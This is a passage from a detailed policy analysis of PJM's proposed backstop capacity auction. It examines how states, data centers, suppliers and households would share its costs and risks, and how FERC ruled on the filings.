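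The contracts are also shorter than the backstop commitment. For a data center that opens in June 2028, the Ohio contract would end in 2040 and the Virginia one in 2042. A Pennsylvania contract with a three-year startup could end in 2036, seven years before the last backstop payment. Virginia's minimum payments continue after the contract ends if the customer stays, but a customer that leaves owes nothing more.

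Timing is also a problem in Virginia, because the 14-year contract and the collateral apply only to customers who sign on or after January 1, 2027. PJM's October formula counts firm growth, so many of the data centers behind the purchase have presumably signed already. They could still belong to the new rate class and owe its minimum payments, but they would not need to sign the 14-year contract or post the $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral.

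The definitions of a new data center also differ. Maryland proposed counting as new only data centers that open after July 1, 2027, while PJM's October formula measures growth from summer 2026. A data center that opened in January 2027 would add to its area's charge but would owe none of it under Maryland's definition. A state can avoid this by using PJM's dates.

### What states have done since January

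Under the July shares, Dominion's zone, AEP's territory in Ohio, ComEd's in Illinois and PPL's in Pennsylvania would together have paid 86 percent of the cost. Whether data centers pay therefore depends mostly on a few state commissions.

Pennsylvania has been the most active of these states, though its model tariff is guidance that utilities can follow when they file their own rates. In June, the state's utility commission approved a settlement in PPL's rate case that includes requirements for large customers, according to PennFuture's *Pennsylvania Environmental Groups Help Secure Rate Protections for Pennsylvanians* (2026). DiGangi reported in *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment* (2026) that by September the commission was preparing to consider ratemaking and curtailing large loads.

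In April, Ohio's utilities commission approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers served by AEP Ohio (WYSU, *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*, 2026). The decision concerned the utility's distribution rates, so the charge wouldn't recover the cost of backstop capacity.

Virginia had its large-load class before January, but the State Corporation Commission left the assignment of generation costs to Dominion's 2027 rate case, a delay that Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticized. The delay may help, because PJM plans to announce the auction's winners on May 10, 2027, and the commission could deal with the backstop charge in the same case. However, the class doesn't cover Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, whose share of the July purchase was nearly twice Dominion's.

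In August, the Citizens Utility Board in Illinois still warned that PJM's registry would not be effective without state action (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*).

New Jersey has the most direct proposal. Senate bill S.731 would make large data centers pay all costs attributable to them, including the backstop charge, according to Base Power Company's *Base urges PJM to contour its backstop procurement proposal*. A data center could gain an exemption by contracting for capacity or by paying for programs that reduce other customers' demand. Base Power sells home batteries, so it has an interest in such programs.

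The exemption would work well only if PJM recognized it too. Suppose a New Jersey data center pays for 100 MW of home batteries after PJM has set its final target. The state excuses the data center, but PJM has already bought capacity to cover it, and the area still owes the money. The remaining data centers would have to pay more. The governors' January promise has the same weakness, because it exempts data centers that secure capacity or agree to be curtailable but sets no deadline for doing either.

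Apart from New Jersey's bill, no PJM state appears to have written a rule for the backstop charge itself. The first charges could not arrive before June 2028, but a commission that waits for the auction results will have less than 13 months before that date to write one. AEP Ohio's tariff took almost 14 months from application to order, and Virginia's case took about eight.

### One charge and two household bills

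Suppose a hypothetical area has a peak demand of 5,000 MW, including 1,000 MW from new data centers. Under the July formula, growth of 1,000 MW would give it about 11 percent of the full purchase, or 756 MW. At an average top-up of $175 per megawatt-day, its backstop charge would be $48.3 million a year.

Under a sound tariff, the state orders the utility to assign the whole obligation to the data centers' suppliers and to collect the backstop charge from the data centers, so households pay none of it. New data centers owe about $48,300 per megawatt a year, which comes to about $14.5 million a year for a 300 MW site.

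If a state has no rule, PJM divides the charge among suppliers by their customers' peak demand. The data centers' suppliers then owe a fifth of the charge, and everyone else's suppliers owe the remaining $38.6 million. A household that adds 3 kilowatts to the peak pays $29 a year if its supplier passes on the full amount.

In both cases, the household's ordinary capacity bill also rises by about $16 a year at the $325 cap once the new plants end the shortfall. The table also shows the result if the area's share stays the same but PJM buys only 630 MW, the Jefferies estimate that Howland reported.

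| Yearly cost to the household | Sound tariff | No state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full purchase: ordinary capacity | $16 | $16 |
| Full purchase: backstop charge | $0 | $29 |
| **Full purchase: total** | **$16** | **$45** |
| 630 MW: ordinary capacity | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 630 MW: backstop charge | $0 | $2.70 |
| **630 MW: total** | **$1.50** | **$4.20** |

A typical Dominion household paid $149.92 a month in July 2025, so a backstop charge of $29 a year would equal about 1.6 percent of its bill. Many households have already paid much more than that because of higher capacity prices, but the backstop charge would last for up to 15 years and would pay for plants that the governors said data centers would fund.

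A tariff can also set the right rate and still fail to collect the full charge if data centers use less capacity than they reserved. Suppose the commission sets the rate at $48,300 per megawatt, but the data centers use only half of the 1,000 MW they reserved. Without a minimum payment, they pay $24.2 million, and the same amount goes uncollected. If the commission lets the utility recover that shortfall from all other customers, the household pays $18 a year. With an 85 percent minimum it pays about $5, and with a 100 percent minimum it pays nothing.

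Minimums below 100 percent are reasonable for a transmission line, because another customer may use the spare capacity. The backstop charge stays the same however much power the data centers use, so states need either a 100 percent minimum or a yearly adjustment that spreads any gap among the large loads themselves. Virginia's rule that lets a customer give up 20 percent of its reserved capacity at no cost after three years' notice is likewise reasonable for a transmission line, but not for the backstop charge unless the other large loads cover the gap.

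### Promises by technology companies

Technology companies have also promised, mainly in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, to keep other customers from paying for their power. In their June letter, the industrial customers and consumer advocates cited the pledge to support assigning the backstop cost to the customers who made the auction necessary. PJM's board cited it when noting that data centers could waive the payments they would receive for cutting demand under PJM's curtailment plan. Chilsen read the pledge as obliging them to waive those payments.

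The second use has mostly lapsed because FERC rejected that plan. The first still depends on the states, because a utility can collect a charge only under its tariff or a signed contract. If a company that made the pledge refuses to pay more than the tariff requires, the utility can't bill it for the difference.

The company that made the pledge may not be the utility's customer. A developer or small subsidiary often signs the service agreement, and it may own little besides the building. Ohio's order deals with a similar problem by letting a data center's financial sponsor post the collateral if the sponsor also signs the contract. A commission could similarly ask the parent company to guarantee the backstop charge in writing.

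The AEP Ohio case is a reason to get the terms in writing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement that the commission adopted, and their alternative settlement would have shifted more costs to households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). Constellation, a manufacturers' group and several power suppliers supported the alternative. The four companies weren't refusing to pay, but a company can sincerely promise to pay its share and still argue that its share should be small.

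A technology company can make its promise binding without state action if it signs a contract for new supply before PJM sets the final target in April 2027. The contract would reduce the amount bought in the auction, and the company would owe payment directly to the plant's owner.

### Do special rates discriminate?

Utilities generally may not charge similar customers different rates without a good reason. Data center companies can argue that a megawatt of their demand uses the same reserves as a megawatt of factory demand.

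Virginia's commission answered that GS-5 is a reasonable separate class because large, steady loads differ from other customers in the costs they cause and the way they use power. Dominion's figures support this. Under the old rates, the customers who would move into GS-5 paid much less relative to the cost of serving them than the customers who would stay in their old class. In 2024, the company earned a return of 6.28 percent on the assets serving the future GS-5 customers, compared with 20.75 percent for those who would stay.

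Pennsylvania reduced the risk of discrimination by applying its model to every large customer, whatever its business. Ohio singled out data centers, which targets the source of the growth more precisely but is easier to attack as unequal treatment. Applying the backstop charge to all new large loads would also match PJM's formula, which treats a new data center and a new steel mill alike.

The objection is harder to answer when a company with a new data center beside an old one raises it, because only the new one would pay. The state can reply that PJM sized the purchase to meet recent growth, which is a good reason to charge the new site more but not to exempt the older one.

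Rules of this sort can fail, as when FERC found that PJM's plan to curtail large loads without their own supply intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). That decision concerned PJM's rules, not state rates, and the jurisdiction finding strengthens the states' position. Pennsylvania's model lets utilities offer interruptible service, and a customer that refuses to cut its demand when told to must pay the difference between the interruptible and firm rates for the whole contract. A state could use this penalty to enforce the exemption for curtailable data centers.

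### Do they drive investment away?

During the commission's review, the Pennsylvania utilities PPL and FirstEnergy asked for the model tariff to start at 200 MW instead of 50, partly because a lower threshold would cover factories as well as data centers. PPL warned of a chilling effect on economic development. It also argued that tariffs from Indiana and West Virginia are poor models for Pennsylvania, because utilities in those states risk building power plants for customers who never use them.

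PPL was right about the difference at the time, but the backstop auction would remove much of it. Pennsylvania's suppliers would pay for power plants on behalf of data centers for up to 15 years, even though no local utility had built the plants. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate wanted a 25 MW threshold, but the commission kept it at 50 MW. Two neighboring 45 MW data centers with different owners would still fall outside both of the model's limits unless the utility chose to include them.

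For data centers, the charge is too small to matter much. In the example, the 300 MW site pays $14.5 million a year. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost $9 billion to build, so 15 years of payments would equal about 2.4 percent of the construction cost. Collateral and long contracts may be a bigger burden, especially for developers without a strong parent company. These terms are also the most likely to discourage projects that were never going to open.

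Ohio offers some evidence that such terms don't stop growth. Six months after the commission ordered AEP Ohio's tariff, PJM was still forecasting about 2,000 MW of new large loads in the utility's territory between 2026 and 2028. Some of those customers had probably signed before the tariff took effect, so the forecast doesn't isolate the tariff's effect on growth.

The charge could matter more to a factory that uses a lot of power and earns little on each megawatt. A state could exempt manufacturers to protect them, but someone else would then have to pay their part of the area's charge.

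Companies may also choose among states. If Ohio charges data centers the full cost and a neighboring state spreads it over households, a developer has a reason to build there instead of in Ohio. RMI's *What PJM States Can Do for Affordable Reliable Electricity* (2026) recommends that PJM's states coordinate tariff terms and cost allocation. Similar terms would remove most of the advantage of moving within PJM, although a developer could still leave the region.

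## Who pays if a data center never arrives, a supplier defaults or a utility leaves

PJM plans to guarantee the auction's winners a price until May 2043, but no data center has promised PJM that it will still be there to pay. A developer can open a site three years late, build half of it, close it in 2036 or move the work to another region. A supplier can go bankrupt, and a utility can leave PJM. In each case, the power plants would still get their money, and other companies and their customers would have to cover the shortfall.

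### If the data center never opens

How much an area owes after a cancellation depends on when the developer cancels. Under the October schedule, utilities report their firm growth before bidding opens on March 1, 2027. If a developer cancels a 300 MW data center in February, the utility can leave it out of the report, and PJM buys about 282 MW less. If the developer cancels in June, PJM has already chosen the plants, and the area still owes its full share.

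In its June proposal, PJM described what would then happen to the data center's backstop obligation:

- State rules may require the original supplier to keep the obligation. If they don't, the distribution utility can assign it to another supplier.
- If the utility does neither, the other suppliers with backstop obligations in the area divide it in proportion to what they already owe.
- If the utility hasn't assigned any obligations in the area, all suppliers there pay according to their customers' peak demand.

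The July rules lead to much the same results. The area's share is fixed, so when one supplier's obligation disappears, the remaining suppliers automatically owe the whole amount.

Suppose an area's share of the purchase is 500 MW, split between a supplier serving data center A (300 MW) and one serving data center B (200 MW). The average top-up is $175 per megawatt-day.

| Yearly charge | A's supplier | B's supplier | All other suppliers |
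|---|---|---|---|
| Both data centers open | $19.2 million | $12.8 million | $0 |
| A never opens, but its supplier keeps the obligation | $19.2 million | $12.8 million | $0 |
| A never opens, and its obligation passes to B's supplier | $0 | $31.9 million | $0 |
| Neither opens | $0 | $0 | $31.9 million |

If A's supplier keeps the obligation, it owes $19.2 million a year for a customer it never had, and it needs a way to recover that money from A's developer, such as an exit fee or collateral. If the obligation passes to B's supplier, B's cost rises from about $64,000 to $160,000 per megawatt a year, even though B opened as its owner said it would. If neither opens and the cost falls on the area's other customers, whose combined peak is assumed to be 5,000 MW, a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of that peak pays about $19 a year.

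Cancellations across the region would also lower the capacity price and so increase the top-up. If the capacity price fell to $140, the top-up on a $500 contract would rise to $360. The area in the example would then owe $65.7 million a year, and B alone would pay about $330,000 per megawatt.

Households would fare better than this suggests. If the market price fell from $325 to $140, the same household would save roughly $190 a year on ordinary capacity, while its backstop charge would be only $39 even if neither data center opened. Widespread cancellations are a greater risk to the data centers that do open, because they could have to pay most of a growing bill.

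A delay of a year or two should do less harm. PJM pays only for capacity that the winning plants deliver, and some may not open until 2032, so the charges will probably start low. A data center due in 2028 that opens in 2030 would miss some of the cheaper years, while one that closes in 2036 would leave others to pay when most of the plants are running.

### What tracking projects would achieve

To address this problem, the Energy Department proposed in October that projects be tracked continuously, in what Howland called a rare filing at FERC. The department also called for accurate and transparent information about demand in its statement on the filing, and said large users should be free to "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need.

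Tracking would be most useful for projects that are late or smaller than planned. If data center A opened with only 150 MW of its planned 300, the utility could tell the state commission early, and the commission could enforce a minimum payment before the cost reached B. Up-to-date records would also stop a utility from assigning an obligation to a site that has not been built.

If a project is canceled, however, tracking only identifies the responsible developer. No one can bill that developer unless it signed a contract or posted collateral beforehand.

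The PJM Inside Lines summary of the October amendment doesn't describe a system for tracking projects through 2043, though PJM could use its registry of large loads for that.

### If a supplier can't pay

If a supplier defaults under the July rules, all the other suppliers that owe backstop charges, wherever in PJM they operate, split the unpaid amount in proportion to their own charges. PJM's board adopted this rule from the June proposal.

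In PJM's example of five suppliers that together owe $90,000 a day, supplier CC in area B owes $30,000. If CC stops paying, the others' charges all rise by half:

| Supplier | Area | Normal daily charge | Charge after CC defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | $18,000 | $27,000 |
| BB | A | $2,250 | $3,375 |
| DD | B | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| EE | C | $24,750 | $37,125 |

After CC defaults, suppliers outside area B cover three-quarters of the loss. But if the utility reassigned CC's obligation within area B, DD would owe the area's full $45,000 and the others would pay nothing extra. Who pays therefore depends on when the default becomes a reassignment. If CC's data center is still running, it will need another supplier, which can take over the obligation within weeks. If CC failed because its data center closed, there may be no one to take over the obligation, and those in area B would have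 good reason to keep treating the unpaid amount as a default.

The July rules don't make clear when that change would happen. In the August 28 draft of its manual, PJM left blank the sections on default allocation, buyers' collateral and utilities that leave.

The same rules cover a plant owner that fails to pay its lateness charges. Suppliers would not get the part of their credit that the owner's collateral didn't cover.

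### The $1.5 million rule

In June, PJM planned to manage suppliers' credit through its existing procedures, which let it review a company's finances and ask for more security. In July, its board replaced that plan with a flat requirement of $1.5 million for every megawatt of backstop obligation. A supplier with 200 MW would have to post $300 million in cash or letters of credit. By late August, PJM wanted suppliers to post the security at least 45 days before the delivery year began.

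Plant owners would post far less collateral than buyers. A seller offering 100 MW at a constant $400 would post $8.76 million, according to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Credit Requirement Update* (2026). A buyer with an obligation of the same size would post $150 million.

In an example from PJM's August presentation, a supplier with 100 MW would owe $20.3 million a year. Its collateral requirement would stay at $150 million for eight years, then fall each year to match the payments still due, reaching $20.3 million in the last year.

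The yearly payment in that example is 100 MW multiplied by $555 for every day of the year, so PJM assumed that the backstop charge would cover the full contract price, not just the top-up. The charge would reach $555 only if the average contract price were the maximum and the market price were zero for 15 years.

The table shows what the $300 million would cover for the 200 MW supplier.

| Top-up per megawatt-day | Yearly charge | Total over 15 years | Years covered by $300 million |
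|---|---|---|---|
| $175 | $12.8 million | $192 million | All 15 |
| $360 | $26.3 million | $394 million | 11.4 |
| $555 (PJM's example) | $40.5 million | $608 million | 7.4 |

At a top-up of $175, the supplier would have to post over $100 million more than it would ever owe. It would also have to post the full sum in 2028, before many of the plants had opened.

Collateral on this scale is expensive even if nobody defaults. If a bank charged 2 percent a year for a letter of credit, the 200 MW supplier would pay $6 million a year in fees, nearly half its backstop charge. For the full purchase of 6,831 MW, suppliers would need to post $10.2 billion and pay about $205 million a year in fees, on top of $436 million in backstop charges. Suppliers would try to pass these costs on to their customers.

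There is still a case for requiring a lot of collateral from suppliers. The charges last much longer than most supply contracts, and a collapse in the market price would raise them just as data centers were disappearing. If a data center and its supplier failed together, the supplier's collateral might be the only money left from either of them. But the collateral helps only if the obligation stays with the failed supplier. If the utility transfers the obligation to another company, that company has to pay, and the failed supplier can eventually get its collateral back.

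### Why competing suppliers were most exposed

A utility with regulated rates can ask its commission to let it recover the cost of collateral from customers. A competing retail supplier has to put the cost in its prices and hope customers accept them. Such a supplier usually owns few physical assets to borrow against, and its contracts may last only a few years, while the charge lasts until 2043.

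The July rules also made it harder to compete for data centers. When a data center changed suppliers, the old supplier stayed responsible until the new one had posted its own collateral and the old one had paid its outstanding bills. This protected everyone else, but a supplier bidding to serve a data center with a 300 MW obligation would need to post $450 million before it could take over. Few suppliers could post that much, so the data center would have less choice and might pay more for its power.

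Suppliers that serve no data centers could also have to post collateral. In its July paper, the board said only that PJM might apply its existing rules for risky members where a utility had assigned no obligations. In the August presentation, PJM extended the $1.5 million rate to these areas. AEP's Ohio territory had a July share of 1,527 MW. If the utility there assigned no obligations, a supplier with 5 percent of the area's demand would apparently have to post about $115 million, even if it served only households. At a top-up of $175, its charge would be less than $5 million a year.

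Cooperatives also had reason to worry. Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative's July share was 1,303 MW, so it would have needed almost $2 billion if it had itself supplied all the data centers involved.

### FERC's response and the October terms

In September, FERC ordered a paper hearing on three subjects, including buyers' collateral, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026). PJM responded in October by cutting the collateral requirement, which suggests that FERC thought it was too high.

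The amendment has a "lower uniform credit rate" and new payment terms, but PJM Inside Lines gives no figures for either. PJM says the changes balance protection against defaults with more flexibility for the companies that must post collateral. The payment terms could mean posting collateral in stages, for example, or paying bills more often so that less money is at risk at any time.

PJM could cut the collateral rate by more than four-fifths, to about $203,000 per megawatt, and still be well protected against an ordinary bankruptcy. The collateral would cover a full year of charges even with a top-up of $555, and a year should be enough time to move a working data center to another supplier. The 200 MW supplier would post $40.5 million instead of $300 million, and its bank fees would fall from $6 million to about $0.8 million.

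A lower rate offers much less protection if the data center itself closes. More of that loss would fall on other suppliers and their customers, unless the states required collateral from data centers. Collateral would be better because it would shift more of the loss to the data center's owner, who decides whether the site stays open.

### If a utility leaves PJM

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has threatened to pull his state out of PJM. But PJM's members are companies, so the state would have to get its utilities to withdraw their transmission lines. PJM added rules for such a withdrawal in June, and its board kept them in July.

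The July rules would have required a transmission owner to pay all of its area's remaining backstop charges before leaving PJM. PJM would have credited the money to new large loads elsewhere in the region, which would otherwise have had to pay more to maintain the plants' income. The transmission owner could still have tried to recover the cost from its own large loads. PJM cited a 2008 FERC decision that a departing transmission owner must pay for the capacity PJM has already acquired for that owner's customers.

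In July, the territories of PPL and PECO in Pennsylvania together had a share of 1,020 MW. At a top-up of $175 per MW-day, their backstop charge would be about $65 million a year. If both utilities left in June 2033, they would owe the remaining ten years of payments, $652 million, at once. PJM's July paper would require the "remaining notional value" and doesn't mention a discount for paying early. At an interest rate of 7 percent, those ten yearly payments would be worth about $458 million when the utilities left.

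The paper doesn't say whether PJM would subtract the market price when calculating the remaining value. If PJM counted the full contract price, as it does in its collateral example, the two utilities would owe much more, $1.86 billion for plants with $500 contracts. If it did subtract the market price, it would have to forecast that price ten years ahead. A forecast that was too low would overcharge the departing utilities, and one that was too high would leave the remaining suppliers to make up the difference.

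A separate rule covered a departing utility whose area had more winning plants than its share of the purchase, which could easily happen because location plays no part in the auction. PJM could choose to keep operating those plants as part of its own system, and the utility would pay for this. If that proved impossible, the utility would have to pay out the rest of the contracts or take over the payments. The rule protects lenders, but it could penalize a utility simply because developers had found good sites in its territory.

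FERC also took up the exit rules in the paper hearing. One weakness of the rules was that, in states with competing suppliers, they charged the owner of the wires for other companies' debts.

In October, PJM moved the duty to the load-serving entities. According to PJM Inside Lines, an entity that leaves PJM remains responsible for its backstop charges for the rest of the term. This wording suggests that the entity can keep paying the charges as they come due, which would avoid the need to estimate future prices, though PJM might still ask for security.

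The change puts the debt on the right company but could be hard to apply for ten years or more. Suppose a supplier serves a data center in PPL's territory, PPL leaves PJM in 2033, and the data center hires another supplier in 2035. If PPL were still in PJM, it would report the switch and the charge would move to the new supplier. Unless the exit agreement lets the first supplier transfer the debt, it could be stuck with the charge until 2043 because of PPL's decision to leave.

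Under either version, Pennsylvania's customers would still have to pay for the plants if the state left PJM. But PJM's last auction cost $16.4 billion, so $65 million a year is probably too little to determine whether the state stays.

### Who bears each risk under the October version

The October summary doesn't mention any change to the July rules for reassigning obligations or sharing defaults, so the table assumes that both remain.

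| What goes wrong | Who pays |
|---|---|
| A utility drops a data center from its forecast before bidding opens | Nobody, because PJM buys less |
| A data center fails to open, shrinks or closes after the auction | Its supplier if the state holds it responsible, otherwise the suppliers of other large loads in the area |
| The utility has assigned no obligations in the area | All suppliers there, and through them mostly households and ordinary businesses |
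| The market price of capacity falls | Suppliers with backstop charges, through larger top-ups |
| A supplier defaults | The supplier's own collateral, then all other suppliers with backstop charges |
| A load-serving entity leaves PJM | That company, for the rest of the term |
| A plant opens late or loses accreditation | The plant's owner |
| A plant's owner doesn't pay its lateness charges | The owner's collateral, then suppliers, which lose the rest of their credit |

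## What federal regulators decided and on what authority

PJM can't hold the backstop auction until FERC accepts the rules, and the White House can't order either to proceed. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives FERC authority over wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. The states keep authority over retail rates and most decisions about which power plants companies may build. The auction involves both levels of government because PJM would pay new plants a wholesale price and the states would decide which retail customers cover it.

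### What the White House can do

The president nominates FERC's commissioners and picks the chairman, but the commission decides cases by vote and must justify each decision with the evidence before it. The current chairman, Laura Swett, attended the January announcement with the two cabinet secretaries and the governors, according to Mondaq's *White House and Governors Call for PJM Emergency Procurement Auction*. In September the commission suspended the plan PJM had drawn up in response to the announcement.

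The Energy Department has its own emergency powers under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, but it can't use them to get a new plant built. It has used them to make the power company TransAlta keep a coal unit in Washington state available. FERC still reviews how companies recover their costs in such cases, and in October it rejected TransAlta's proposal for the second time, according to Troutman Energy Report.

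The Department of Energy can also propose rules to FERC, which must consider them but may reject them, as it did in 2018 with a plan to support coal and nuclear plants. In the backstop case, the department filed a notice of intervention, which made it a party with the same formal standing as a state's consumer advocate. It urged PJM to comply promptly with FERC's order.

### How PJM's rules change

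PJM normally changes its rules by filing a proposal under section 205 of the Federal Power Act. FERC has 60 days to respond, and if it does nothing, the new rules take effect. FERC considers whether the proposal is just and reasonable and free of undue discrimination, not whether a better one exists. It can accept the filing, reject it, or suspend it for up to five months while it investigates, but it can't use section 205 to rewrite the proposal. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled in *NRG Power Marketing v. FERC*, a case about earlier PJM capacity rules, that FERC may suggest only minor changes, which require PJM's consent.

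PJM must consult its members at least seven days before it files a tariff change, but they can't veto the change. This allowed the board to file its own plan in July even though the members had supported a different one. PJM presented the amendment to them on October 22, seven days before filing it.

Under section 206, FERC can impose a change that PJM hasn't proposed, either in response to a complaint or on its own initiative. It must first show that the existing rules are unlawful and then that its replacement is just and reasonable. This usually takes much longer. In February 2025, FERC opened a section 206 case about data centers built next to power plants, and that December it ordered PJM to write new rules. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains that, under FERC's order, states regulate the retail sale to the data center, while FERC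 regulates wholesale sales and transmission, including how costs are divided.

A state commission can decide which retail customers pay a wholesale charge, but it can't protect households by refusing to let a utility recover the charge at all. In *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that states must treat FERC-approved wholesale costs as legitimate expenses when they set retail rates.

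Early in 2026, the Joint Consumer Advocates pointed out a gap between the two authorities, saying they couldn't see what a state could do if PJM billed a supplier that serves no data centers.

### Why *Hughes v. Talen* doesn't rule out the contract

The backstop contract closely resembles one that the Supreme Court struck down in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016). Maryland's utility commission wanted a new gas plant in the state and doubted that PJM's yearly prices would be enough to get one built. It chose a developer, Competitive Power Ventures, and ordered the local distribution utilities to sign a 20-year contract for differences. The developer had to sell the plant's capacity in PJM's auction.

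All eight justices then on the Court agreed that Maryland had no authority to set the price it guaranteed the developer, whether or not that price was fair. FERC had approved the auction price as the rate for capacity sold in the auction, and Maryland had guaranteed a different rate for the same sale.

PJM's contract calculates the top-up the same way, but PJM has written the backstop auction into its federal tariff, as section 18 of Attachment DD (PJM, 2026). If FERC approves that section, the top-up becomes part of the federal wholesale rate, so it can't conflict with that rate.

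The Court's ruling was narrow, so states may still support new plants in other ways, as long as payment doesn't depend on the plant selling capacity in the auction. In a statement that FERC published with the April 2026 order extending the price collar, Commissioner David Rosner cited New Jersey's recent award of support to 355 MW of storage and a recent Maryland law that would let the state's commission procure more than 800 MW of batteries. Both are far smaller than the regional gap of 6,831 MW.

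A plant's opponents could also argue that FERC is intruding on the states' control over power plants. FERC rejected a similar argument in 2020, when defending a price floor for state-subsidized plants. According to JD Supra, FERC asserted that it "has jurisdiction to regulate [PJM's] procurement of capacity" and that affecting state matters doesn't by itself make a wholesale rule unlawful. The argument also looks weak against the backstop auction, because nobody has to build a plant and a state can still refuse to permit one.

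The price is the more serious legal risk. Maryland's contract would have been struck down at any price, but PJM's could be struck down if its price isn't just and reasonable. Consumer advocates' complaints about the $555 limit and the lack of bid screening bear directly on that test. Owners of existing plants also have an argument, based on an earlier FERC decision. Before Maryland acted, PJM let some new plants keep a favorable price for three years, and FERC refused to extend that period because it thought new and existing plants should earn the same price. FERC has now accepted a guarantee of up to 15 years for new plants alone. It can change its policy if it gives good reasons, and a shortage is one, but challengers would probably cite its earlier reasoning in any appeal.

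### The order of September 29

FERC took the full 60 days to answer the July filing. PJM had expected this and scheduled bidding to open the next morning (PJM, 2026), so even a short suspension would have delayed the bidding.

FERC accepted the filing but suspended it for five months and ordered a paper hearing on cost allocation, transmission owners' exit rules and suppliers' collateral. It also opened a section 206 case and encouraged PJM to skip the hearing by making a new section 205 filing.

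*FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) described FERC's decision as partial approval, while PJM Inside Lines says FERC "largely accepted" the proposal. Both descriptions are fair, because FERC formally accepted the filing and left most of its terms alone, but PJM could not use any of them until the suspension ended.

If the hearing in the section 206 case had shown that PJM's division of the cost was unlawful, FERC could have imposed its own. The invitation to refile offered a faster route, because a new filing would start another 60-day clock and PJM would write the replacement itself.

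Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate and one of the harshest critics, asked FERC to reject the filing, which it said could leave ratepayers, not data centers, paying for the new plants (*OPC asks federal regulators to reject PJM 'backstop' procurement of generation*). FERC declined to reject it, but made the division of the cost one of its hearing topics. It set no hearing on the advocates' objections to the seller's side of the auction, such as the lack of bid screening. For developers, this was the most useful part of the order because it left the terms on which they would bid unchanged.

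### Impatience at FERC

Swett's use of the word "mess" in September followed months of criticism of how PJM makes decisions. In May she called its process for consulting members "slow where it must be fast, opaque where it must be transparent". She also said it was vulnerable to vetoes and that she had a "great appetite for aggression when the country's future hangs in the balance", Utility Dive reported. She scheduled a conference for July 23 to find flaws in PJM's governance and ways to fix them. PJM replied that it appreciated her interest and looked forward to taking part.

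E&E News' *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction* reports that commissioners had threatened to exercise more authority over PJM. They could do that under Section 206, but the process would be slow. FERC itself delayed the backstop auction by five months with its order. That delay is easy to defend because its purpose was a lawful division of the cost, but PJM can fairly say that it did not cause all of the delay.

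Other commissioners put more weight on the states and the market. Rosner wrote in April that "PJM market price signals cannot do the job alone", and that PJM needed the states because they control siting and can procure power plants themselves. He voted for the collar somewhat reluctantly, warning that extending it without further reforms would make matters worse. He included the backstop auction among the measures that could get plants financed in the near term. In January, Commissioner Judy Chang hoped for "real progress" by the end of 2026 in bringing new competitive supply online, but the auction is now due in March 2027, too late to contribute by then.

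### The plan to cut off data centers first

PJM's board approved two filings in July, as the American Public Power Association reported. The backstop auction was supposed to bring in new plants, and a companion plan would have managed the shortage until they opened.

The companion plan had two main parts. The Interim Resource Adequacy Service would have let PJM require new large loads without their own supply to cut demand first in a shortage, as its board had proposed in January. The "bring your own new capacity" rules set out how a customer could avoid this requirement by finding new supply.

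FERC rejected both on October 9 and accepted only the large-load registry and definition. Some of the plan appeared to be outside FERC's jurisdiction, and PJM had not shown that the rest was just and reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

The jurisdiction problem arises because a data center is a retail customer. States regulate the terms of retail service, which normally include whether the customer gets firm power or power that the utility may interrupt. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Supreme Court let FERC set payments for customers who cut their demand, but those customers had volunteered to sell their cuts in a wholesale market. PJM's plan would have imposed cuts on customers who hadn't volunteered.

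Two identical neighboring data centers, one opened in 2027 and the other in 2030, illustrate the discrimination problem. Both would draw the same power in a shortage, but PJM would cut off only the newer one. PJM could answer that the region had enough capacity until the newer one arrived. Better evidence in a new filing might support that argument, but it wouldn't fix a lack of jurisdiction.

The backstop charge also treats new large loads differently from other customers, but the October 9 decision is less of a threat to it because PJM bills load-serving entities, which are wholesale buyers, and leaves the retail side to the states.

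States can still pass their own curtailment rules, as Texas did in 2025 for new customers of 75 MW or more. PJM's states would have to act one by one, though, and a data center in a state without a rule would benefit when data centers in neighboring states cut their demand.

### A weaker reason to sign a private contract

The curtailment plan would have given data centers a strong reason to find their own supply. Without it, their main remaining incentive under PJM's rules is to avoid the backstop charge, which isn't enough for many of them.

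A 300 MW data center that opens in 2028, in a state that passes the full charge on to it, would owe about $14.5 million a year under the July formula, assuming PJM makes the full purchase and the top-up is $175 per megawatt-day. To cover itself with a private contract instead, it would need 282 MW of accredited capacity, and if that cost $175 per megawatt-day more than the market price, the premium would be $18 million a year. The premium is higher than the charge because the private contract covers all of the data center's demand, while PJM buys only what the region lacks after counting existing plants.

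The threat of being cut off could easily have made up the $3.5 million difference. If the owner spreads the site's $9 billion cost over five years, each hour of complete shutdown wastes about $205,000, so an expected loss of 17 hours a year would have made the private contract the better deal. A site with backup generators would have to expect more hours of cuts to reach that point, and PJM's board expected cuts to be rare and short. The threat would therefore have mattered mainly to owners who put a very high value on uninterrupted power, as many owners of AI data centers probably do.

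A smaller auction would weaken the incentive further. Suppose PJM bought only 630 MW, which is Jefferies' low estimate as reported by Howland, and the drop came only from lower forecasts. The same data center would then owe about $5 million a year, while its private contract would still cost $18 million more than market capacity. In a state that spreads the charge over all customers, the data center would save even less by signing a private contract.

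The loss of the curtailment plan matters most for data centers that open after 2028/2029. They add nothing to their area's share of the backstop cost, so the plan was the only PJM rule that would have pushed them to bring new supply. Some will sign contracts anyway to lock in energy prices or meet their own climate goals.

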